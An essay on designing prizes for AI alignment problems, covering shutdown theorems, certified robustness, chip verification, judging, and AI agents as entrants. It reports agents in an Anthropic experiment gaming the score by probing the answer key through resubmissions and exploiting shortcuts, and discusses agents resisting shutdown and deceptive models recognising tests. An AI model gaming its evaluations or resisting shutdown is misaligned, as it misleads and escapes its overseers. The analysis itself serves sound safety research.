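A theorem doesn't depend on how many inputs anyone can run. Researchers have tried to state mathematically the alignment problem of building an agent that people can switch off. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets five requirements for such an agent. It must have an incentive to shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, no incentive to prevent the press, and no incentive to cause it. It should build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, it should pursue its ordinary goal.

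Rewarding an agent for shutting down when someone presses a button can give it a reason to make a press more or less likely, depending on the size of the reward. Suppose the agent's ordinary work is worth 10 points if it stays on, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. The agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but either effort reduces the value of its work to 9.

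| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent the press | Cause the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10.0** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

The agent picks the option with the highest number in each row. A reward of 10 works because it matches the value of staying on. If the agent then finds an opportunity that makes its work worth 20, leaving the button alone is worth 15 and preventing the press is worth 18.1, so it prevents the press. Soares and colleagues examined more sophisticated ways of balancing the two outcomes, but none met all five requirements, and they called the problem "wide-open".

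In *The shutdown problem*, which grew out of an entry to the AI Alignment Awards, Thornley (2024) proves that the difficulty extends well beyond agents that maximise a score. Under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the shutdown button to be pressed, or to stay unpressed, will try to bring that about. Agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence the button later. To avoid this, a designer has to build an agent that violates at least one of the conditions.

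Thornley expects a solution to have three parts: conditions on the agent's preferences, a proof that agents meeting them will allow shutdown, and a method of training agents to meet them. A proof checker, a program that tests whether every step of a formal proof follows from its starting assumptions, could verify the proof. A proof with an invalid step couldn't win, and the judges wouldn't need to follow a long argument.

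But an entrant could still exploit a bad definition. If the sponsor's mathematical model gives the agent no way to influence the button, every agent meets the second and third requirements. If the sponsor leaves out the fifth requirement, an agent that never does anything can win. If the assumptions contradict one another, an entrant can prove any statement, including the one the sponsor asked for.

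Researchers also disagree about which definition is right. In *Human Control* (2023), an agent solves a shutdown problem if its expected benefit to people is not negative. Suppose an agent does one unit of good in each of 99 cases, but in the hundredth it ignores the shutdown button and does 50 units of harm. It would pass this test because it does 0.49 units of good on average, but it isn't the kind of agent Soares and colleagues had in mind. A proof checker can't settle which definition is right, because it would accept a correct proof about either one.

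A correct theorem may also have little bearing on real agents. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) counts six assumptions behind Thornley's first result, including that the agent plans by working backwards from its final choice. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises an argument based on theorems by Turner and colleagues about agents' tendency to avoid shutdown. One of its objections is that the theorems describe what happens under most rearrangements of an agent's goals, which reveals little about how a particular agent will behave.

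A sponsor could deal with some of this by testing its definitions before opening the main contest. It might pay $5,000 to anyone who describes an obviously unsafe or useless agent that meets the definitions, and offer the main prize only after several months without a new example. It should pay for a proof that the requirements cannot all be met together as well as for a solution, and could give partial credit for a proof that covers a special case. Even an entry that won the full prize would not give developers a way to train a real network to have the right preferences, or to check that it has them.

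### Robustness to small changes

An image classifier can give the wrong answer after a change to the image too small for a person to notice. Testers can search for such changes, but one kind of search may miss changes that another finds. A certificate is stronger evidence because it proves that no change within a stated limit can alter the answer.

For a classifier f, an input x and a limit ε, the condition is

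f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ with size at most ε

For example, suppose a classifier with two inputs, a and b, answers "yes" when 3a − 4b is positive. At a = 2 and b = 1, the expression equals 2, so the answer is "yes". The distance from this point to the boundary between "yes" and "no" is 2/√(3² + 4²) = 0.4, so no change smaller than 0.4 can alter the answer. For a larger network, software can calculate, layer by layer, the range of values each neuron might take when the input changes by up to a set amount. It certifies the answer if the same label scores highest throughout the final range. These ranges are usually wider than necessary, so the method fails to certify many inputs whose label no such change could alter.

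A prize could pay for certified accuracy, the share of hidden test images that a classifier both labels correctly and certifies as robust. If it labels 90 of 100 images correctly and can certify 70 of those, it scores 70%. The score has to include accuracy because a program that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust. Certified accuracy is easy to check, allows partial credit and is hard to game if the verifier recalculates the certificates itself. According to the research organisation Rethink Priorities, the FTX Future Fund, a charitable funder, once suggested a prize for a related target, near-perfect resistance to adversarial attacks in vision without any loss of average performance.

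The weakness is the definition of a small change. Turning a photograph slightly alters thousands of pixels, so the result may fall outside the limit even though it looks almost the same. In text, changing "not" to "now" alters one letter and can reverse the meaning, so a model that gave the same answer to both would be wrong. Attackers can also write entirely new prompts for a language model. A certificate would be useful for a camera that reads road signs, but it wouldn't show what a model is trying to do.

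### Checking what AI chips are doing

Governments might agree to limit the training of powerful models. Each would want evidence that the others were complying, preferably without inspecting their software or data. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has argued for modifying data centres so that their chips can run finished models but can't train new ones.

One way to do this is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. Suppose several groups jointly train a model with a trillion parameters and must exchange two bytes per parameter at every step. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, each exchange takes about four and a half hours, so 100,000 steps would take about 50 years. If each group can hold the whole model, chips running a finished model mostly send and receive text, which needs far less capacity.

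A sponsor could test a working prototype on real machines by running a secret mixture of permitted and forbidden jobs, then scoring the device on how many forbidden jobs it stopped and how many permitted ones it disrupted. The sponsor could give partial credit for a lower cost or for withstanding tampering for longer. Entrants would need access to expensive chips, so the sponsor would probably have to provide a test cluster as well as the prize money.

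The test has to include people trying to get round the device. Some training methods exchange updates only every few hundred steps. If the groups in the example exchanged theirs every 500 steps, the 50 years would fall to about 37 days. A government that owns the data centre could also spend years and a lot of money attacking the hardware, while a prize sponsor might hire ten people for a month. If the device survived that month, that would be good evidence that it would stop a careless cheat, but much weaker evidence that it would stop a determined state.

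A verification device doesn't make any AI system safer by itself, and it has little value if nobody installs it. An advance market commitment would therefore suit it better than a single payment for a prototype. The sponsor could promise to pay part of the price of the first 10,000 devices, so the developer would receive the full reward only if people wanted to buy them.

### No answer to check against

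Sponsors have neither a planted answer to the central problems of alignment nor a way to calculate one. In the hardest version of the latent-knowledge problem, nobody can tell whether the model's report is honest. Holden Karnofsky worried in *Consider trying the ELK contest* that challenges like this could make it very difficult to solve alignment by experiment alone.

Supervising a system more capable than its supervisors poses much the same difficulty. A sponsor can imitate it by asking people without medical training to supervise a model on medical questions that doctors can answer. If the volunteers reach 70% accuracy by trusting the model and 85% with an entrant's method, and doctors reach 95%, the method has closed 60% of the gap between volunteers and doctors. This measure is easy to score and gives partial credit. But the sponsor can't use it when the model knows more than any doctor,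 because no one can supply the answers to compare against.

Passing a test is much weaker evidence that a model is honest if a deceptive model could recognise the test. Suppose judges think there is a 20% chance that a system is deceptive, and an honest system would always pass their tests. If a deceptive system would fail 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of deception to about 2%. If it usually recognises the tests and fails only 5% of the time, a pass leaves the chance at about 19%. More tests of the same kind won't help if the system recognises those too.

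Judges asked to decide whether someone has solved alignment as a whole would face all of these problems at once. The judges and the entrant could each say that the other can't prove whether the method will work. Neither could settle the dispute by testing the method on a superhuman system, because the method is supposed to be ready before anyone builds one.

### A billion dollars and a panel

Some people have suggested offering a huge prize anyway, arguing that the sponsor has nothing to lose because it keeps its money unless someone succeeds. In autumn 2022, a researcher at Rethink Priorities spent about 16 hours on the idea and was "mildly excited" about it, but only if the sponsor ran the contest especially well. The researcher thought the contest would probably cost between $10 million and $2 billion.

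The researcher estimated the benefits of an alignment prize by starting from the Millennium Prizes, seven awards of $1 million each for famous mathematical problems, and guessing that they had attracted seven million hours of work. An alignment prize one-fortieth as attractive would bring in 175,000 hours, at about $5,700 an hour for a $1 billion purse or $570 for a $100 million purse. These figures assume that the sponsor pays the whole purse. If nobody wins, the sponsor pays only the running costs, but it may have directed many talented people to a badly chosen question.

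The main obstacle, according to Rethink Priorities, was that nobody had a "Billion Dollar Question". Such a question would have to be hard, open to outsiders, and important enough to justify the money, and a winner would need clear evidence of having answered it. The researcher also warned that a large prize could draw people into making AI more powerful instead of safer, and that a vague question could embarrass the whole field. Paying alignment researchers very large salaries might be better, because they would work on the problem full time.

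Judging also takes expert time, so the sponsor does have something to lose. If a billion-dollar purse attracts 1,000 serious-looking entries and three experts each spend ten hours on every entry, that is 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work for one person. Few people are qualified to judge the entries, and most of them could be doing alignment research instead.

One proposal for making the judging more credible is to require agreement between experts who usually disagree, such as Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. If each independently has a 10% chance of accepting a bad solution, the chance that both accept it is 1%. But if each has a 70% chance of accepting a good one, the chance that both accept it is only 49%. Their errors may also not be independent, since a deceptive system that fools one expert may fool the other for the same reason. Christiano and Yudkowsky have already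 spent years disagreeing about whether one of Christiano's approaches was promising, so outside researchers might reasonably doubt that any entry would satisfy both.

Builder-and-breaker tournaments would turn the method behind the ELK prize into a regular competition. In one version, judges rank builders only against builders and breakers only against breakers, so a breaker who is assigned an unusually strong proposal can still do well. Anonymous written debates would keep reputations out of the judging.

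A contest to find flaws in alignment proposals would probably be a good way to find talented people and expose bad ideas, and a sponsor could pay for each flaw. But if a proposal survives ten people who tried to break it, that is weak evidence that it would work on a system more capable than any of them.

Another option is to wait several years and pay for the work that turned out to matter. Supporters note that judges would know much more by then, and that the sponsor could invest the money while waiting. At 15% a year, it would double in five years. Waiting is much harder on researchers, who need an income now. If a researcher discounts future money at 10% a year and sees an even chance that the sponsor will still exist and choose fairly, $1 million promised in ten years is worth about $190,000 today.

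A sponsor can disappear, as happened with the FTX Future Fund. It listed alignment prizes among the projects it wanted to support in 2022, and its parent company, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went bankrupt that November.

Later judges could see which ideas other researchers had used, but they would find it much harder to reward work for preventing a catastrophe. If no catastrophe had happened, they would struggle to tell whether the method had worked or the danger had never existed.

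The table grades the candidates, including the search for planted flaws, on the four requirements for a win condition. The most valuable wins are generally the hardest to check. Predicting small trained networks and verifying the use of chips look like the best compromises for a sponsor who wants both an enforceable rule and a valuable result.

| Candidate | Can a verifier recognise a win? | Is it hard to game? | Is there partial credit? | How valuable is a win? |
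|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting random networks from their weights | Yes, with a long sampling run | Yes, if the computing meter is sound | Yes, a continuous score | Low by itself |
| Predicting trained networks from their weights | Yes, unless the event is too rare to sample | Mostly, with many varied networks | Yes, a continuous score | High if it works on large models |
| A theorem about shutdown | The proof, but not the definitions | Only if the definitions are sound | Some, for special cases | Modest without a training method |
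| Certified robustness | Yes, by recalculating the certificates | Yes, if accuracy also counts | Yes, the share certified | Modest, and limited to small changes |
| Verifying what chips are used for | Yes, by testing a prototype | Partly, but a state could attack it for years | Yes, for cost, accuracy and resistance to tampering | High if governments install it |
| Finding planted flaws | Yes, from the organisers' record | Partly, because planting leaves traces | Yes, for each flaw | Moderate, and uncertain for natural flaws |
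| Worst-case latent knowledge | Only failures | No | Yes, for forcing new counterexamples | Very high |
| Supervising more capable systems | Only in imitations | Not against a deceptive system | Yes, in imitations | Very high |
| "Alignment solved" | No | No | No agreed scale | Highest of all |

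## Do checkable problems still need a prize when AI agents can attempt them?

In its 2025 results, ARC Prize argued that existing AI systems could reliably automate any task if the underlying model contained enough knowledge of the subject and the task gave a feedback signal that a program could verify. On such a task, an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself, can propose a solution, read the score, revise the solution and try again. A good win condition supplies that feedback signal, so a sponsor who has written one may no longer need outside competitors and could instead rent computers to run agents on the problem.

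### The price of an attempt

Suppose each attempt by an agent costs c, including the cost of checking it, and has an independent chance q of succeeding. The sponsor stops at the first success or when its budget runs out. If the whole search has a chance P of success, its average cost is

P × c/q

A prize with the same chance of success costs on average

P × V + K

where V is the purse and K is the cost of running the contest. Buying attempts is cheaper when c/q is less than V + K/P.

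A $1 million prize that costs $200,000 to run and has a 40% chance of producing a winner would cost its sponsor $600,000 on average. If an AI agent's attempt costs $500 and succeeds once in 1,000 times, the sponsor could get the same 40% chance by paying for up to 511 attempts and stopping at the first success, at an average cost of $200,000.

But the sponsor rarely knows q. If there is an even chance that current agents can't solve the problem at all, the sponsor must be willing to pay for about 1,600 attempts to keep the overall chance of success at 40%, and the average cost rises to about $600,000, the same as the prize. A sponsor who buys computing also bears the whole loss if the problem turns out to be impossible, whereas entrants bear most of that loss in a prize competition.

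Expensive checking also favours the prize. If each attempt takes $5,000 of an expert's time to check, checking adds $2 million to the average cost of the first search. A prize with 200 entries would need $1 million of checking, because entrants discard most of their failures before submitting.

### Agents as entrants

Entrants can rent the same agents as the sponsor. The ARC Prize received 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams in 2025. Faisal reports that 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries in 2026, although this total covers two contests and the 2025 total covers one. Entries per team rose only from 10.4 to 11.6, so most of the growth came from additional teams. Agents may have helped newcomers build a working entry, but the contest was also better known by then, and it's impossible to separate the two explanations using these figures. Submissions to the paper track, which people have to read,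 rose from 90 to 708.

Some entries were themselves built from agents. In ARC-AGI-3 games, Frieder's agents try short batches of actions to test guesses about the rules. They record which rules they have confirmed or ruled out, and save useful scripts in files that remain available when a model's working memory fills up. The system does not train on the test games, yet it scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. The agents can learn by experiment because each game responds to their actions.

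### Two Millennium problems

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute announced seven Millennium Prizes of $1 million each. One is for settling whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop speeds that grow without limit in a finite time, according to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that this can happen when a fluid starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. Another model then took 17 hours to write it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

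The search looked a little like a prize contest. OpenAI gave separate groups of agents versions of the problem that would prove or disprove smoothness, encouraged them to try different approaches, and passed useful ideas between groups. When agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the company moved others to the search from the remaining Millennium problems. But one company ran every team, so no team had a reason to hide its progress.

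Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports an estimate by OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck that the computing cost several million dollars. That is more than the purse, which OpenAI doesn't intend to claim. The company wanted to show what its coming models could do, so R was far larger than V in the entry calculation. The prize probably still influenced the choice of problem, since OpenAI had set its agents to work on all the open Millennium problems.

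Those millions paid only for the last stage of the work. OpenAI and a rival team, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, both relied heavily on a method that two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed over several years. Most specialists were using computer simulations at the time, but their method needed no computers. If a sponsor had bought the same computing ten years earlier and had today's models, it would still have had to find a substitute for that method.

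In November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof runs to about 17 million lines of code, and two organisations that support the proof assistant Lean endorsed it the day after the announcement. A referee reading one line a second for eight hours every working day would need more than two years to finish it. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) notes that Alpöge did not release the proof as a traditional research paper.

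Passing a proof checker isn't enough to win the Clay prize. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a solution must appear in a refereed publication, survive at least two years of examination and gain general acceptance among mathematicians. If the institute then thinks the solution merits detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people to examine it. It can relax the publication conditions if experts advise that a solution is likely to be correct. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published two weeks after Alpöge's announcement, the institute acknowledged that it wrote the rules when computer proof checking was far less developed, but it stood by their principles, which it described as correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

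The Clay prizes rely on mathematicians to judge proofs, which is slow, even though the problems look like ideal examples of checkable work. An agent can search for a proof that Lean accepts, but no program can measure how close that proof is to general acceptance among mathematicians.

The rules are less clear about credit. They provide for awards to one person, or to several solvers or their heirs, but don't mention AI systems. They let the institute include the author of earlier work in an award if a solution depends crucially on that work, so Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could receive part of the Navier–Stokes money. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) raises questions about authorship, credit, and open access to the tools that produced the result.

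There is also disagreement about whether OpenAI's proof answers the right question. Scientific American reports that the problem "as written" is solved, but that many experts imagined a version without the outside force that the method depends on. Some may see the force as a loophole. The rules require solutions to be judged against the official description, which includes the versions OpenAI settled, so the wording favours the company. For most of the other problems, the rules let the institute pay only a small prize for a counterexample that leaves a slightly reworded problem open, but they have no such provision for Navier–Stokes. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description, told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled the problem had been solved.

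### Answers without understanding

The Clay Mathematics Institute expects that getting from the Riemann announcement to rigorous human understanding will be arduous. For a sponsor who wants that understanding, a solved problem is only a proxy. It can fail in the way the causal form of Goodhart's law describes, since getting the problem solved may not produce the understanding.

A person who solves a famous problem has usually developed ideas that others can use, so a solution used to be good evidence of understanding. But a machine can produce a correct proof from which readers learn very little. Buckmaster described the first AI-generated proof that Alpöge sent him as "the most horrendous I have ever read" and apologised for the quality of one of the three papers they released.

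Whether people can understand a machine's proof matters a lot for the Clay prizes, because the institute hopes to deepen human understanding, but it matters less to a sponsor who mainly wants an answer, such as whether a set of requirements for safe shutdown contradicts itself. If a proof showed that it does, researchers could stop looking for an agent that meets all the requirements, even if nobody yet understood the proof. Mathematicians can also study a machine's proof afterwards, already knowing that it is right.

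A prize that pays as soon as Lean accepts a proof gives the solver no reason to help with that study. The sponsor could pay $400,000 for the checked proof and keep $600,000 for the clearest explanation anyone publishes in the next two years. The sponsor would need judges to choose the explanation, but they could concentrate on that because Lean would already have checked the proof.

### Automated researchers on an alignment task

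The best test of agents on a scored alignment problem comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only a weaker model's help. The weak model stands in for people who will have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

In the main task, the models had to say which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The weak model labelled the training examples, often wrongly, and the agents had to find a way of training the strong model that made good use of those labels. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered, as in the earlier example of volunteers supervising a medical model:

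(S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak model's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy after training with the weak model's help, and C is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels.

Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the two people worked far fewer hours and were tuning known methods instead of looking for new ones. Even so, many sponsors would gladly pay $18,000 to close most of a gap like this.

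The agents shared findings and code through a forum, but when Wen and colleagues gave them no direction, they soon concentrated on a few ideas, such as having the strong model learn from its own answers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without direction, the agents scored almost three times as much as the people had, but well short of 0.97. In the more successful run, the researchers had given each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. A sponsor who buys 1,000 attempts from copies of one model shouldn't count them as 1,000 independent attempts.

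The agents also gamed the score. On a mathematics version of the task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak model. On a coding version, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge to see which ones worked. They also identified which programs came from the same AI model, then used the fact that some models made more mistakes than others.

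Some agents attacked the scoring system. An agent could find the correct label for an item by changing one answer, resubmitting and checking whether its score rose. The agents did this for the five answers they were least sure of, but with unlimited submissions they could have uncovered the whole answer key. The researchers detected and disqualified entries that cheated, but they had not predicted any of these methods.

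Submission limits helped little. Wen and colleagues found that a cap suppressed the gaming only if it was extremely strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Under any practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully. This makes the evidence from Kaggle less reassuring. Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting there, but the contestants were people, who mostly had no reason to attack the leaderboard. An agent that keeps trying whatever raises its score may find an attack unprompted. Even a sealed test set is only a partial defence, because some of the shortcuts in mathematics and coding also worked on harder questions the researchers had held back.

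The researchers tested whether two legitimate methods that the agents had developed on the chat task were also useful on the other tasks.

| Test | Best method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Chat preferences, where the agents developed the methods | 0.97 | Lower |
| Mathematics | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Coding | 0.47 | Below zero |

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems and found an improvement of half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary describes it as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so they may not have tested the best method at that scale. They suspect they set up the trial poorly, but also note that the agents tend to find ideas that exploit features of the particular models and data they start with.

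In a follow-up from August 2026, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for failures such as deception and flattery. Anthropic contrasts these with harder tasks such as eliciting latent knowledge, where no benchmark can show conclusively whether a fix works and human judges might miss an agent's errors. Agents are therefore a good substitute for a crowd of contestants mainly on problems that already suit a prize.

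### Problems that may resist agents

A problem with a clear score may still be harder for agents than weak-to-strong supervision was. Anthropic notes that its researchers deliberately chose a task unusually well suited to automation. Existing methods had left most of the gap open, which gave the agents a lot of room to improve, and each training run took less than two hours, so they could test many ideas. If a problem needs a rarer idea or slower experiments, q will be smaller or c larger, and the sponsor could spend its whole budget without getting a solution.

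A sponsor also has to count the cost of unsuccessful searches. OpenAI's agents generated about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they attempted, and only about 130 billion went into solving Navier–Stokes. Much of the rest presumably went into problems they didn't solve, although the company moved agents off the other Millennium problems before finding out whether they could solve them.

### What a purse still buys

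A prize can require winners to publish their methods, as the ARC Prize does. This is an advantage over leaving a problem to AI companies. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, for example, but outsiders can't use the model that found it. It is not an advantage over buying computing to run AI agents, because a sponsor who does that can also publish everything the agents produce.

A better reason for a prize, especially in alignment, is independence from the companies that sell access to AI agents. A sponsor who rents agents to look for flaws in a laboratory's models may end up renting them from that same laboratory. An open contest can attract people who have other tools and no stake in the result. But many entrants will use the same few commercial models, so the sponsor may have to reserve some prizes for work that anyone can repeat with an open model.

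People also choose starting points that a sponsor trying to raise a score as cheaply as possible probably would not. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. The winning system in 2025 scored 24% on the private puzzles. The small model was far below the 85% threshold, but researchers can find out more from it about learning from little data than they could from another compressed commercial-sized model.

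Prizes can also pay people to find and fix problems that nobody has specified. In October 2026 the Vesuvius Challenge made 33 progress awards totalling $40,750, including 15 of $250. One went to Ehimen Nathaniel, partly for noticing that reduced versions of the released scans kept only the first slices of the scroll. Others went to people who made the tools work on their own kinds of computer. An agent could write many of these fixes in an afternoon, but the organisers couldn't have ordered a fix for a fault they didn't know about. They learned of the faults because many people were using the data for their own reasons.

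Prizes are becoming less useful for finding recruits. The ELK contest's organizers could treat a good proposal as evidence of the entrant's talent, but an entrant today may have an agent write the proposal. Sponsors can still interview the best entrants and ask them to defend their ideas, though this takes more expert time.

### Sorting a flood of entries

A prize attracts more attempts when each one costs less. By the earlier entry calculation, a $1 million prize that someone is sure to win can support 200 attempts at $5,000 each, or 20,000 if agents cut the cost to $50 each. A program might score 20,000 attempts in a day, but a judge who spent ten hours on each would need about 100 years.

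A cap on entries per person is easy to run and encourages entrants to choose their best work. But it also penalises productive, honest teams, and entrants can evade it with extra accounts unless the sponsor checks identities. The sponsor could also ask entrants to explain their work on video. Such videos are harder to fake in bulk, though an entrant can learn a script, and someone has to watch them.

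An entry fee discourages people from submitting work they don't believe in. If a careless entry has a 1 in 20,000 chance of winning $1 million, it is worth $50, so a $100 fee should deter it. But the fee would also deter students and people in poorer countries, some of whom might be the outsiders the sponsor wants. A refundable deposit is fairer. Suppose the sponsor takes $200 and returns it if the entry passes a basic check. A careless entry that passes 2% of the time costs its author $196 on average, while a serious one that passes 90% of the time costs $20. Entrants still need $200 up front, and a sponsor that keeps the deposits must persuade them that it isn't rejecting entries to make money.

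Machine checking works best when it can settle whether an entry is correct. For a mathematical problem, the sponsor can require proofs in Lean and reject any that fail the check. A person then only has to confirm that the formal statement means what the sponsor intended, and if the sponsor supplies the statement, this has to be done only once. Entrants bear the cost of writing the formal proof. That cost is falling quickly, but entrants who can afford good agents still have an advantage.

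For essays and research proposals, an AI model can only predict which entries deserve a judge's time. Suppose 20 of 10,000 entries are good. A filter that rejects 95% of the bad ones and passes 90% of the good ones cuts the judges' reading from 10,000 entries to 517, including 18 good ones. But the two good entries it rejects may well be the strangest, and finding strange ideas is a main reason to open a problem to everyone. Entrants can also run a similar model themselves and rewrite their entries until they pass. The sponsor should therefore send the judges a random sample of the rejected entries to estimate how many good ones the filter is losing.

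The Clay Mathematics Institute avoids a flood of entries by not accepting submissions. It assumes in its rules that any plausible solution will be "effectively unmissable", so it waits for journals and other mathematicians to screen proposed solutions. This suits a few world-famous problems, but a sponsor with an obscure problem can't expect anyone else to screen its entries.

A sponsor can avoid some of these troubles by having agents try its problem before it announces the prize. Spending $20,000, about what the weak-to-strong experiment cost, is a sensible precaution for a $1 million prize. If the agents solve the problem, the sponsor saves most of its money. If they cheat, it can fix the scoring before any entrant finds the same trick. If they fail, that is some evidence that the problem needs people, but ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months, so the sponsor should repeat the trial when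 stronger models appear.
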